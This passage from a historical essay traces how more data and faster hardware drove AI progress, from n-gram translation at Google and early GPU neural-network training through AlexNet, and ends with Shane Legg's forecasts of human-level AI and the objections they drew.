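Training on a billion words with correct answers cut errors by about two thirds for "then" and "than" and by nearly half for "among" and "between". Adding guessed answers helped a little at first but then increased errors, probably because the cases on which all ten versions agreed were not a fair sample of the language. The result therefore depended on having many correct answers, and for most language tasks people have to produce these by hand. Banko and Brill calculated that people would need 1.5 million hours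 to check the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection, which would cost $15 million at $10 an hour. They thought better tools might reduce this to a few hundred thousand dollars.

They also examined the errors that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent of them, the useful clue was a word that had not appeared in training, so more text might help. In 42 per cent, the nearby words did not determine the answer, as in "It's like you're king of the hill". More text of the same kind would not have fixed these errors, because the program would have needed some understanding of the whole sentence.

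### Words that never settle down

James Curran and Miles Osborne of the University of Edinburgh doubted Banko and Brill's advice to put collecting more data ahead of developing new methods. In *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002), they combined three sets of newspaper and newswire text, totaling 1.145 billion words. After every five million words, they recalculated how common each word was and compared the estimate with its final value.

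Estimates for very common words settled quickly, and most were within about 10 per cent of their final value after five million words. Estimates for some other words were less stable. "Tightness" occurred 2,652 times, normally plenty for a reliable estimate, but it was very rare until it suddenly became popular. "Cricket" had two periods of frequent use and then disappeared. The simple model assumed that every word has a fixed chance of appearing at any point, but words come in bursts because newspapers write about the same events for weeks.

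Curran and Osborne concluded that large collections call for more work on models. They accepted that more text improved the estimates for many words, and they did not measure how well any program performed a task, so their result doesn't contradict Banko and Brill's curves. But counting more text cannot fix the estimate for "tightness", because the word has no single correct frequency. A program has to take account of what the text is about, which requires a better model as well as more text.

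### Two trillion words at Google

In 2007 Jeff Dean, the Google engineer whom Hinton later credited with betting on computing, was one of five researchers behind a translation system that used the noisy-channel formula as IBM had. Human translations are scarce, but the language model needs only ordinary text in the target language, which Google had in enormous quantities.

Franz Och, who led the work, had previewed it in 2005. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the slide he showed to a workshop of translation researchers. It showed that each doubling of the training text, up to more than a trillion words, improved translation quality by the same amount. One co-author remembered that the audience was visibly shaken because years of their research seemed to have become irrelevant within a minute.

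In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues trained on up to two trillion tokens (words, punctuation marks and similar units) and stored as many as 300 billion n-grams. Earlier groups had used three or four billion words. The new system translated better, but at an equal gain per doubling of text, five hundred times as much text gave only about nine such gains. Nine more would have required roughly a quadrillion words. In 2014, another group built a language model from 975 billion words of web text and gained between 0.5 and 1.4 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, depending on the language. BLEU scores a translation by counting the word sequences it shares with human translations. As Saphra and colleagues note, it may therefore have overrated systems that were themselves built from word sequences.

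The Google team called its deliberately crude algorithm Stupid Backoff. If the program has to score "wheelbarrow" after "the red" but the three words never appear together in the training text, it drops the first word, looks up how often "wheelbarrow" follows "red", and multiplies that ratio by a fixed penalty of 0.4. If the ratio is 5 in 50,000, or 0.0001, the score is 0.00004. The scores do not add up to one, so they are not proper probabilities. The best method of the time corrected for this but needed much more calculation. Brants and colleagues found that the gap in quality between the two methods narrowed as the training text grew. In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explained that the practical advantage of Stupid Backoff was that many computers could each work out part of the table.

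Smaller groups eventually caught up. In 2013 an academic team with modest hardware won the annual contest for translation into English, after other researchers had written far more efficient software for storing n-grams. By then, according to Saphra and colleagues, the well-funded laboratories had turned to other ways of improving translation, because each further gain from more text also required doubling the hardware.

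### The unreasonable effectiveness of data

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), drew a general recommendation from this experience in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They took the title from an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner on why simple mathematics describes nature so well. They argued that language can't be described so simply, since even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages, and that researchers should stop looking for an elegant theory and learn from what people have written. With enough text, they wrote, memorising examples is a good policy, and simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate ones with less.

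According to the article's abstract, reproduced in the newsletter KDnuggets (2009), the argument applies only where people already do the task and leave large amounts of data behind. Translators and newspaper writers leave such data, but nobody leaves behind a billion examples of designing an experiment or running a company for a year. This condition helps explain why translation and speech recognition improved before most other language tasks.

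*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* closes with advice to learn from unlabelled text, which is much more plentiful than labelled text. Developers of modern language models do this. But the paper also recommends nonparametric models, which keep the detail of the data and grow with it, much as a table of n-grams does. Modern language models are neural networks with a fixed number of parameters, and training has to compress what the text contains into them.

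Kenneth Church, who had helped bring statistical methods back into language research, worried that the field had moved too far toward them. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, recalled that in the 1990s "all we wanted was a seat at the table". He thought the easy gains were nearly used up, and that students would need the linguistics and the old objections to statistical methods, including Minsky's, that his generation had set aside. He expected translation researchers to use richer and richer descriptions of grammar and meaning.

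He was right that n-grams were reaching their limits. But Google's statistical translator relied on a table of phrases until a neural network replaced it in 2016, and no description of grammar or meaning from those years had a lasting effect on the system. Researchers did turn away from the methods of the 1990s, but they adopted connectionist methods rather than linguistic ones.

The main weakness of n-grams appears in a sentence such as "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are missing." A model that uses only the last four words before "are" has "the old wooden cabinet" as its context and will favour "is". Training it on a thousand times as much text only strengthens the error. An n-gram table also treats "dog" and "hound" as unrelated entries, so data about one does not improve predictions for the other. A neural network can represent similar words by similar numbers and use a much longer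 stretch of text. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained both kinds of translator on increasing amounts of English and Spanish text, and found the neural one worse with little data and better with a lot. Banko and Brill's learners had also changed rank with scale. In the same year, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured the regular improvement of neural networks with more data.

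Google's two trillion tokens are comparable to the amount of text developers used to train language models in the early 2020s, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between a translation component of 2007 and a chatbot. Training a neural network takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a network with 70 billion parameters needs about 8×10²³ FLOP to learn from two trillion tokens. Counting n-grams in the same text takes perhaps a few dozen operations per token, about ten billion times fewer. More computing would have done little to improve the counts once they were complete, while a neural network could use it to learn much more from the same text.

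None of these researchers predicted that enough text would produce general intelligence, or gave any dates. Banko and Brill limited their conclusion about data to the choice between confusable words and only suggested trying it elsewhere. Halevy and colleagues wrote about language and related fields, and Church wrote about what to teach students. Mercer remarked in 2013 that the price of computing had fallen by 35 to 40 per cent a year since the 1960s, halving about every year and a half. Moravec and Kurzweil had built forecasts on similar figures, but Mercer was more cautious, even about his own project. According to Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992), a short conference report, a researcher from Carnegie Mellon University asked him how he meant to deal with his translation system's 15 per cent error rate, and he answered that he did not know whether machine translation would be a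 success.

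## Training neural networks on graphics processors, 2004–2012

Training a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than Google's counting of word sequences. Between 2004 and 2012, a few small groups found that graphics cards, designed for video games, could do this arithmetic cheaply. The first groups only wanted their existing programs to run faster. Later ones used the speed to train much larger networks, and some began to argue that size mattered more than new methods.

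### Why graphics cards suit neural networks

The multiplications and additions that make up most of neural network training can be arranged as matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose a layer has N inputs and M units, and the computer handles L examples together. Put the weights in a matrix W with M rows and N columns, and the inputs in a matrix X with N rows and L columns. The total input to every unit, for every example, is then

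W × X,

a matrix with M rows and L columns. To find one number in it, the computer takes one unit's row of weights and one example's column of inputs, multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the products. The backward pass and the weight changes in backpropagation each need one more multiplication of the same kind.

Warden's *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (2015) gave the example of a typical layer that multiplies a 256 × 1,152 matrix by a 1,152 × 192 matrix. This takes 57 million multiplications and about as many additions. None of the 49,152 numbers in the answer depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units can compute them all at once. Warden also reproduced timings for the network design that won the 2012 image recognition contest. Layers that consist of such multiplications took 95 per cent of the time on a GPU and 89 per cent on an ordinary processor.

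An ordinary processor devotes much of its circuitry to storing data it may need soon and deciding which instruction comes next. This helps programs that make many choices, but matrix multiplication involves hardly any. A GPU devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic and applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. It can also read its own memory several times as fast as an ordinary processor reads main memory, provided the program reads the data in order. Moravec noticed in 1976 that most of a PDP-10's circuitry stood idle while it fetched one instruction after another, and a GPU leaves much less of its circuitry idle.

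### The first speed-ups

Researchers had tried graphics hardware in the 1990s. Gauntt (2010) describes a 1998 program that ran one kind of neural network up to five times as fast on a Silicon Graphics workstation by using its drawing functions.

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ordinary ATI graphics card to find text in images. Their network examined an 11-by-11 window around each pixel to decide whether the pixel was part of any text. Graphics cards were built to draw, so they had to express the network's matrix multiplication as drawing. They stored the two matrices as textures, the images that a game wraps around objects, and had the card paint a rectangle over the whole screen. The colour of each painted pixel was one number in the product. The network ran about 20 times as fast as on the processor alone, even though preparing the textures took nearly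 nine tenths of the remaining time. They used the card only to run a network that had already been trained.

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a neural network on a graphics card in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), hoping to shorten the three weeks or more that training a handwriting recogniser could take. On a network with 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia card was 3.3 times as fast as their basic program on a Pentium 4. But Intel's library of matrix routines ran 2.2 times as fast as the basic program on the same Pentium, so the card was only about one and a half times as fast as well-written processor code. With 200 hidden units, the Pentium was faster. An ATI card ran at seven times the speed of the basic program, but it stored numbers in only 24 bits. Training makes many tiny changes to the weights, and these were lost in rounding, so the finished network made about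 twice as many errors.

The next step was convolutional networks, which LeCun had used for digits. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) rewrote each convolution as one matrix multiplication, in both the forward and backward passes. A program can do this by copying each small patch of the image into a column of one matrix and each feature detector's weights into a row of the other. Because the patches overlap, the program copies the same pixels several times. This wastes memory, but Warden explains that the regular pattern of memory access more than makes up for it. The GPU version ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original program, and tuned CPU code ran 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast.

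These gains were modest, and none of the three groups claimed that bigger networks would be more intelligent. But Steinkraus and colleagues did forecast that the speed-up from GPUs would grow with each generation, because GPUs were improving faster than CPUs. Graphics cards cost $200 to $500, and gamers paid for a new generation every year or two. They wrote that machine learning on specially built machines, by contrast, usually ended in disaster, because the machines were expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. One of them had seen this happen with analogue chips, the technology that the DARPA panels had hoped for in 1988. Prices already supported the forecast in 2005, when, according to figures cited by Gauntt, a billion FLOP/s cost $39 from graphics chips and $312 from Pentium 4 processors for some kinds of work. The forecast was right, and it was more accurate than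 Moravec's 1998 remark that the advantage of graphics hardware might be fleeting.

### From faster training to larger networks

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write ordinary calculations for its cards in a language close to C instead of expressing them as drawing operations. Ian Buck, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, had moved to Nvidia and led the work.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng of Stanford University argued for using the speed of graphics processors to train larger networks. They worked on deep belief networks, the kind that Hinton, Osindero and Teh had trained layer by layer in 2006. The deep belief networks that they found in the literature had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted 100 million. Banko and Brill and the Google translation team had shown the value of more text in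 language processing, and Raina and colleagues suggested by analogy that larger deep networks, or more training examples, might bring very significant gains.

The measurements covered only running time. On a fully connected network of 45 million parameters, one GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core processor took about 35 hours, so the GPU was 72.6 times as fast. On a small network it was 12.9 times as fast. The gap widened mostly because the processor took longer per parameter on larger networks. From the second-smallest network to the next size up, the processor's time per parameter more than tripled, presumably because it spent longer waiting for data from memory, while the GPU's fell by about 15 per cent.

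The 70-fold speed-up and the 100 million parameters belong to different networks. The largest network had 96 million parameters and connected each unit only to a patch of the image. On smaller networks of this type, the GPU was about ten times as fast. Raina and colleagues said the GPU cut training for the largest network from several weeks to about a day, a bigger gain than those measurements imply. Their bet on scale was reasonable, but they did not report whether any of the large networks recognised anything better than a small one.

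Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, wrote his own GPU code and described it in a course report, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (Krizhevsky, 2009). The code ran convolutions, which accounted for 90 per cent of training time, 125 to 150 times as fast as an Intel Core 2 Duo. Some of that gain was probably due to comparing it with simple processor code. A group working on speech recognition measured only a sixfold gain over a well-tuned Intel library. Krizhevsky's network trained in 20 minutes on 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, but it classified only 58 per cent of new pictures correctly, compared with about 65 per cent for his best result with other methods. He thought the next step was to add more convolutional layers.

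In 2010, Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland set a record for recognizing handwritten digits, which was the first strong evidence that faster computing could also improve accuracy. Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained fully connected networks, without convolution, and updated the weights after every image, much as researchers had done in the 1980s. Their best network had five hidden layers and about 12 million weights, took nearly five days to train on a GPU, and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35 per cent. A smaller network with about 1.3 million weights misread 0.49 per cent.

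The program also kept stretching, rotating and distorting the training images, so the network hardly ever trained on the same image twice. This replaced collecting new data with more computing, but somebody had to know which distortions leave a digit readable. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms, though they expected the best results from combining the two. This was the plainest case for scale that any of the GPU researchers had published by then, but it rested on a task that was already nearly solved, and their largest network misclassified only 14 fewer digits than their smallest.

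### Sixteen thousand processor cores

Google instead sought more computing power by joining many ordinary machines. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues, including Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng, trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million still frames from YouTube videos. They used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores for three days. The frames were 200 pixels square, while typical experiments of the time used pictures 32 pixels square. The network learned to reproduce the unlabelled frames, and in doing so it developed a unit that responded to human faces and another that responded to cats. The face unit distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7 per cent accuracy, on a test where always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8 per cent.

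They then added labels and trained the network to sort photographs into about 22,000 categories. It got 15.8 per cent right, against 9.3 per cent for the previous best. In Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blogger who had joined the company credited the advance simply to more computation, which explains part of it. The same network reached 13.6 per cent when trained with labels but without the YouTube frames, so most of the improvement over earlier work came from training a large network on millions of labelled pictures. The unlabelled video, which received most of the attention, added about two points.

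The Toronto group's network of the same year shows how much depended on how researchers used their computing power. Both groups reported results on an older collection of about 9 million photographs in roughly 10,000 categories. Google's network classified 19.2 per cent correctly and the Toronto network 32.6 per cent, though the two groups may have divided the photographs differently for testing. The Toronto group trained its network on two graphics cards. Google's cluster was on paper about fifty times as fast, assuming that a processor core of 2012 could do very roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

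*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) distinguishes between using many machines, sometimes called scaling out, and using faster chips, or scaling up. Ng's group at Stanford soon showed how much more economical scaling up could be by training a billion-parameter network on three machines full of GPUs in a couple of days.

### AlexNet

The Toronto network is known as AlexNet, after Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and many researchers who had ignored neural networks changed their minds. ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs that paid online workers had sorted into about 22,000 categories. The contest used 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and a "top-5" error meant that none was right.

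In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a network of eight layers, five of them convolutional, with 650,000 units and 60 million parameters. It was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on a single GeForce GTX 580, a gaming card that sold for about $500. They split the units evenly between two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the training images.

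Training this network took an estimated 5×10¹⁷ FLOP. Ninety passes through the training set processed about 1.1×10⁸ pictures. Running the network forwards on one picture takes about 1.4×10⁹ FLOP, and training on it takes about three times as much because each layer needs three matrix multiplications instead of one. At full speed, the two cards could have done about 1.5×10¹⁸ FLOP in the time training took, so the program used about a third of their theoretical capacity. If a good CPU had been ten times slower than one card, a single training run would have taken it nearly four months, and researchers need many runs to find a good design.

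AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers using hand-designed image features, had 26.2 per cent. AlexNet's team averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first learned from all 15 million ImageNet pictures. One network trained only on the contest pictures had an error of 18.2 per cent, eight points lower than the runner-up's. The 15.3 per cent result took considerably more computing than the week on two gaming cards that people often credit for it.

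Krizhevsky and colleagues measured what several of their choices contributed:

| Choice | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified units instead of older ones | a smaller network reached a set training error six times as fast |
| About twice as many units in most convolutional layers, using two cards | top-5 error down 1.2 points |
| Rescaling each unit's output by its neighbours' | top-5 error down 1.2 points |
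| Overlapping regions when summarising a layer's outputs | top-5 error down 0.3 points |
| Averaging over ten cropped versions of each test picture | top-5 error down 1.3 points |
| Averaging five networks instead of one | top-5 error down 1.8 points |
| Adding two networks pre-trained on 15 million pictures | top-5 error down a further 1.1 points |

They took some of these measurements on the 2010 contest data and others on the 2012 data, and the effects need not add up. Still, the gains in the last two rows came mainly from extra computing and extra labelled pictures, and they account for about a quarter of the winning margin. The measured effect of doubling the units is probably slightly too low, because the smaller network kept its later layers at full size.

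Rectified units show the role of both ideas and computing power, because they were an idea that saved computing time. If the sixfold speedup had held for the full network, training it with older units would have taken about a month. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without rectified units.

The remaining techniques dealt with overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. This can easily happen when a network has fifty times as many parameters as training pictures. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained on randomly shifted and mirrored crops, and used dropout, which switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half whenever the network sees a training example. Units then can't rely on particular partners, so they learn more generally useful features. Dropout roughly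 doubled the number of training steps needed, and was practical only because each step was fast. Removing either measure led to substantial overfitting, but they gave no error rates for those versions.

ImageNet's labelled images made it possible to train a network as large as AlexNet, but the runner-up had the same images. AlexNet won because its method kept improving as the network grew. Its rivals relied on hand-designed features, which left much less to learn, so they would have gained less from a week of GPU training.

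### The forecast and what followed

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their experiments suggested their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". They said the size of their network was limited by the memory on the cards and the training time they would tolerate. They also wrote that they were still many orders of magnitude short of the part of the human visual system that recognises objects, a kind of comparison with the brain that Hinton had made before. Unlike Raina and colleagues, they had evidence for their expectation that scale would help, since their results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer. But that expectation concerned image recognition, and they gave no rate of improvement and no date. They did not discuss general intelligence, although Sutskever later became one of the best-known advocates of scale.

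The best top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell to 11.7 per cent in 2013, 6.7 per cent in 2014 and 3.6 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for a trained person. The contest used the same training pictures throughout, so bigger datasets did not cause the improvement.

Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford came closest to testing the forecast as written. Their 2014 network kept most of AlexNet's ingredients but had up to 19 layers, with smaller feature detectors and about 144 million parameters. It trained for two to three weeks on four newer cards, which on paper amounts to around twenty times the computing used to train AlexNet. A single network had an error of 7.0 per cent, compared with 18.2 for AlexNet. A few design changes contributed, but much of the gain came from scaling up the same approach.

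In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network with 34 layers did worse than one with 18, even on its own training pictures. They fixed this by adding the input of each block of layers to its output, so that the block only had to learn a correction. With this change the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one, and a 152-layer version won the contest. It had about as many parameters as AlexNet but used more than ten times as much arithmetic on each picture. Faster GPUs alone would not have taken networks past a few dozen layers.

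New methods also reduced the computing needed to match old results. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated in 2020 that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. They estimated that hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have made computing about 11 times cheaper over the same years. As with chess, the relative contributions of methods and hardware depend on the level of performance chosen, and AlexNet's accuracy was low by 2019 standards.

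The other half of the forecast, bigger datasets, also held up, but training on them took a lot of computing. In 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained on 300 million pictures labelled by software, with about a fifth of the labels wrong. This raised one standard network's accuracy on ImageNet, with one guess per picture, from roughly 77.5 to 79.2 per cent. On other vision tasks, accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the data grew by the same factor, as it had for Banko and Brill. The training run occupied 50 GPUs for two months, since Google had bought more chips instead of waiting for faster ones.

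## Legg's 2009 forecast of human-level AI in the 2020s

Shane Legg read about the GPU speed-ups soon after they appeared and used them in a forecast of human-level AI, which the GPU researchers had not attempted. In 2009 he worked at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London, and had already written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Every December he reviewed his predictions on his blog. In the 2009 review, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he forecast supercomputer speeds, described the software he expected and gave a probability distribution for when "roughly human level AGI" would arrive. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

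### Supercomputers up to 2030

Legg charted the speed of the fastest computers over fifty years, using their scores on LINPACK, a benchmark that measures how fast a computer solves a large set of equations in 64-bit numbers. His first two points after 2010 were for machines that were already partly built. He marked the next point in grey because he trusted it less. It was for a machine of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (an exaflop) in 2019, and IBM was discussing how to build one.

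People had told Legg in 1990, and again in 2000, that such growth could not last another decade. He predicted that it would roughly continue, with computing power reaching about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, even if growth slowed a bit after 2020. He had doubted Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate was rising. Compiling the chart made him think there was some evidence for it, but he did not expect the rise to last much longer.

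The first forecast, made ten years ahead, was one or two years too early. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers twice a year by LINPACK score, put Japan's Fugaku first in *November 2020* (2020) at 4.4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a little under half of what Legg had predicted. Fugaku passed 10¹⁸ only on a separate benchmark that allows less precise numbers. The first exaflop machine in the ranking was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which scored 1.1×10¹⁸ in TOP500's *June 2022* (2022). China may have reached an exaflop sooner. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) mentions two Chinese exaflop systems that their owners had not submitted to TOP500, one of them reportedly running for more than a year.

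The second forecast looks much worse. TOP500 (2026) reported that the fastest machine in November 2026 was China's LineShine, at 2.2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Top speed had risen only fivefold in six years and would have to rise another 45-fold in about three years to reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

But builders of the largest computers no longer aim for this ranking. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the record low number of new entries to AI data centres, which take most of the new hardware. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest such sites together have the computing power of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers, so the two sites could in principle reach 2×10²¹. In the 64-bit numbers that LINPACK uses, an H100 is about thirty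 times slower, and the two sites together would stay below 10²⁰. Neural networks rarely need 64 bits, so for the purpose Legg cared about, the hardware passed his figure years early.

Legg was too optimistic about desktop computers. In a talk in London on 31 October 2009, he assumed that machines of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be widely available on desktops by the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, called this "a fairly modest extrapolation" and not very contentious. According to Legg, a PC with two high-end graphics cards reached about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2009. Two of Nvidia's best gaming cards of 2025 reach about 2×10¹⁴, a twentyfold gain in fifteen years. Legg had expected a hundredfold gain in little more than ten.

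### Computing power as a solved problem

Legg concluded from these trends that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" in deciding whether AGI was possible, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He thought faster machines would still help, because researchers could use them to search for algorithms and could run less efficient ones. He also mentioned a recent paper reporting roughly hundredfold speed-ups from graphics cards on large deep belief networks. This was presumably the one by Raina and colleagues, whose best result he rounded up.

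Legg did not say how much computing AGI would need to run or to train. Unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, he did not estimate the brain's computing power, so his post included no calculation to support his claim that hardware would be sufficient. But his date also did not depend on a figure that nobody could verify.

One reader objected that the brain runs on about 30 watts, so something must be wrong with the hardware of the time. Legg replied that, as a rule of thumb, a processor's power use rises with the square of its clock speed. A core running at a tenth of the speed uses a hundredth of the power, so a hundred of them use as much power as the original core and do ten times the work, provided the problem can be split into parallel pieces. He thought this was why neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, use so little energy, and he saw GPUs as a step in the same direction.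 The rule holds only over a limited range. Legg also conceded that GPUs were still many orders of magnitude away from the brain.

### Reinforcement learning and a substitute for cortex

Legg divided the brain's design into two main problems, so he expected the algorithms to come from two sources. The first problem was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Neuroscientists had found evidence that the brain uses temporal difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon. They disagreed about which of three versions the brain uses, and Legg expected an answer in a year or so. When he asked leading researchers whether they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning system within ten years, they said they already had a good idea of how it worked.

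The second problem was the cortex, which he called "the really tough nut to crack". Neuroscientists were about to get much more detailed wiring diagrams, but he did not find these very enlightening and thought cortex research would be of little use to AI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning researchers would build models to do the cortex's job within ten years. These would be "hierarchical temporal generative models", which have several layers, from simple features to abstract ones, and learn how a stream of data unfolds over time well enough to produce more of it. He listed deep belief networks and three other lines of research that might lead to such models.

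He also had a general method in mind. In his October talk he described MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, a mathematical ideal that combines a perfect predictor with a search for the most rewarding action. MC-AIXI had learned to play noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple version of Pac-Man without being programmed with good strategies.

In the comments, a reader who had read many neuroscience papers saw nothing in them that was clearly useful for AGI. Legg replied that the findings were hints. For example, people had often told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but its presence in the brain suggested otherwise. He thought each such hint narrowed the range of designs a researcher had to search.

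None of the four lines of research he listed became the basis of today's leading systems, and researchers had largely abandoned deep belief networks by the mid-2010s. His general description proved much more accurate. A language model has many layers, learns from sequences and generates new ones, and the first transformers appeared in 2017, within his ten-year timeframe. But the description was loose enough to fit several other designs, and people still disagree about whether a language model fills the role of cortex.

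Reinforcement learning also became important, both for game-playing programs and for the later stages of training language models. But neuroscience contributed less than Legg suggested. Computer scientists had worked out temporal difference learning in the 1980s. Neuroscientists used it in the 1990s to explain brain recordings, which provided a reason to trust the existing method.

### The distribution and Shulman's objection

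Legg wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted AGI in 2025, and that he had now tried to be more precise. His most likely year was still 2025, but his mean was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. His 90 per cent range ran from 2018 to 2036. He joked that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

Carl Shulman objected that Legg's range was too narrow. He argued that other people with similar intelligence and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would give very different dates, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before he could be 90 per cent sure. Legg answered that few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that his sample might be biased. Shulman pointed to Josh Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who knew both AI and the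 study of the mind and disagreed very strongly with Legg. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that he did not expect cognitive science to help much with AGI.

That reply does not answer Shulman's objection. A forecaster may have good reasons to trust his own field over another, but Legg had, by his own account, read little cognitive science, and 90 per cent confidence left hardly any room for his having misjudged that field. The objection would stand even if AGI arrived in 2028, because one event inside a range cannot show that 90 per cent confidence in the range was justified.

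On 31 December 2011 Legg repeated the forecast and gave it a mathematical form, a log-normal distribution with mode 2025 and mean 2028, assuming nothing "crazy" such as a nuclear war. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the event cannot happen in the past and the late dates form a long tail. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that bell curve, then

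mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2).

Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years and the mean 16. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ:

16/13 = e^(3σ²/2), so σ² = (2/3) × ln(16/13) ≈ 0.138.

The median is 13 × e^0.138, or 14.9 years, which falls near the end of 2026. (If Legg meant the middle of 2025 and 2028 instead of the beginning, the median moves to about mid-2027.) His distribution therefore gave AGI roughly even odds of arriving by now. If AGI has not arrived, the forecast could still be right, because the same curve gives a 5 per cent chance of arrival after mid-2039.

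In an interview that year, Legg gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. His log-normal curve reaches those levels in about 2021, at the end of 2026 and at the start of 2036. The interview answers spread the probability much more widely, especially towards late dates, as Shulman's objection called for. Legg did not explain the difference, and he may have been answering quickly.

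### The proto-AGI of 2019

In the 2011 post, Legg also expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" sooner, within eight years. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned instead of programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

When the deadline passed at the end of 2019, people revisiting the prediction in an online discussion could not name such a system. One noted that researchers had rudimentary learned versions of each ability, but apparently nobody had tried to combine them. DeepMind came much closer in May 2022 with Gato, a single transformer that could caption pictures, hold a simple conversation, play Atari video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Some participants then counted the prediction as nearly right, and one guessed that a determined group could have built a qualifying system in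 2019.

A strict reader would call the prediction wrong because Gato was more than two years late, did not process sound, and usually needed extra training before it could do a task unlike those it had learned. The guess about 2019 is plausible, since transformers and the training data existed by then, but nobody can test it. Legg was also a founder of the company that built Gato, so its arrival is weaker evidence of foresight than if strangers had built it. Still, in 2011 few researchers would have expected one network to learn all those tasks within eleven years, and his list of abilities was specific enough to check.

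In the 2011 interview, Legg also said he thought researchers would be getting close to human-level AI when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it sees and apply what it had learned in one game to another. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen, but it trained a separate network for each game, so it met only the first of these conditions.

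### Legg's explanation in 2023

Legg explained his reasons more fully in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the world's supply of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use more of both increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Better algorithms would then make computing and data more valuable and attract more investment. He calculated that in the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected "big things" to start happening then.

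This argument is better than the one in the 2009 post, and it describes the following years well. But the post does not mention the growth of data or a human lifetime's worth of it, and Legg's optimism about algorithms there is based mainly on neuroscience. He may have held both views and written down only the one he was excited about that year. His dates do not quite match either, since he wrote in 2009 that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years. Kurzweil's influence is easy to believe, because the post discusses Kurzweil's growth curve, but the account of the 2001 reasoning relies on Legg's memory.

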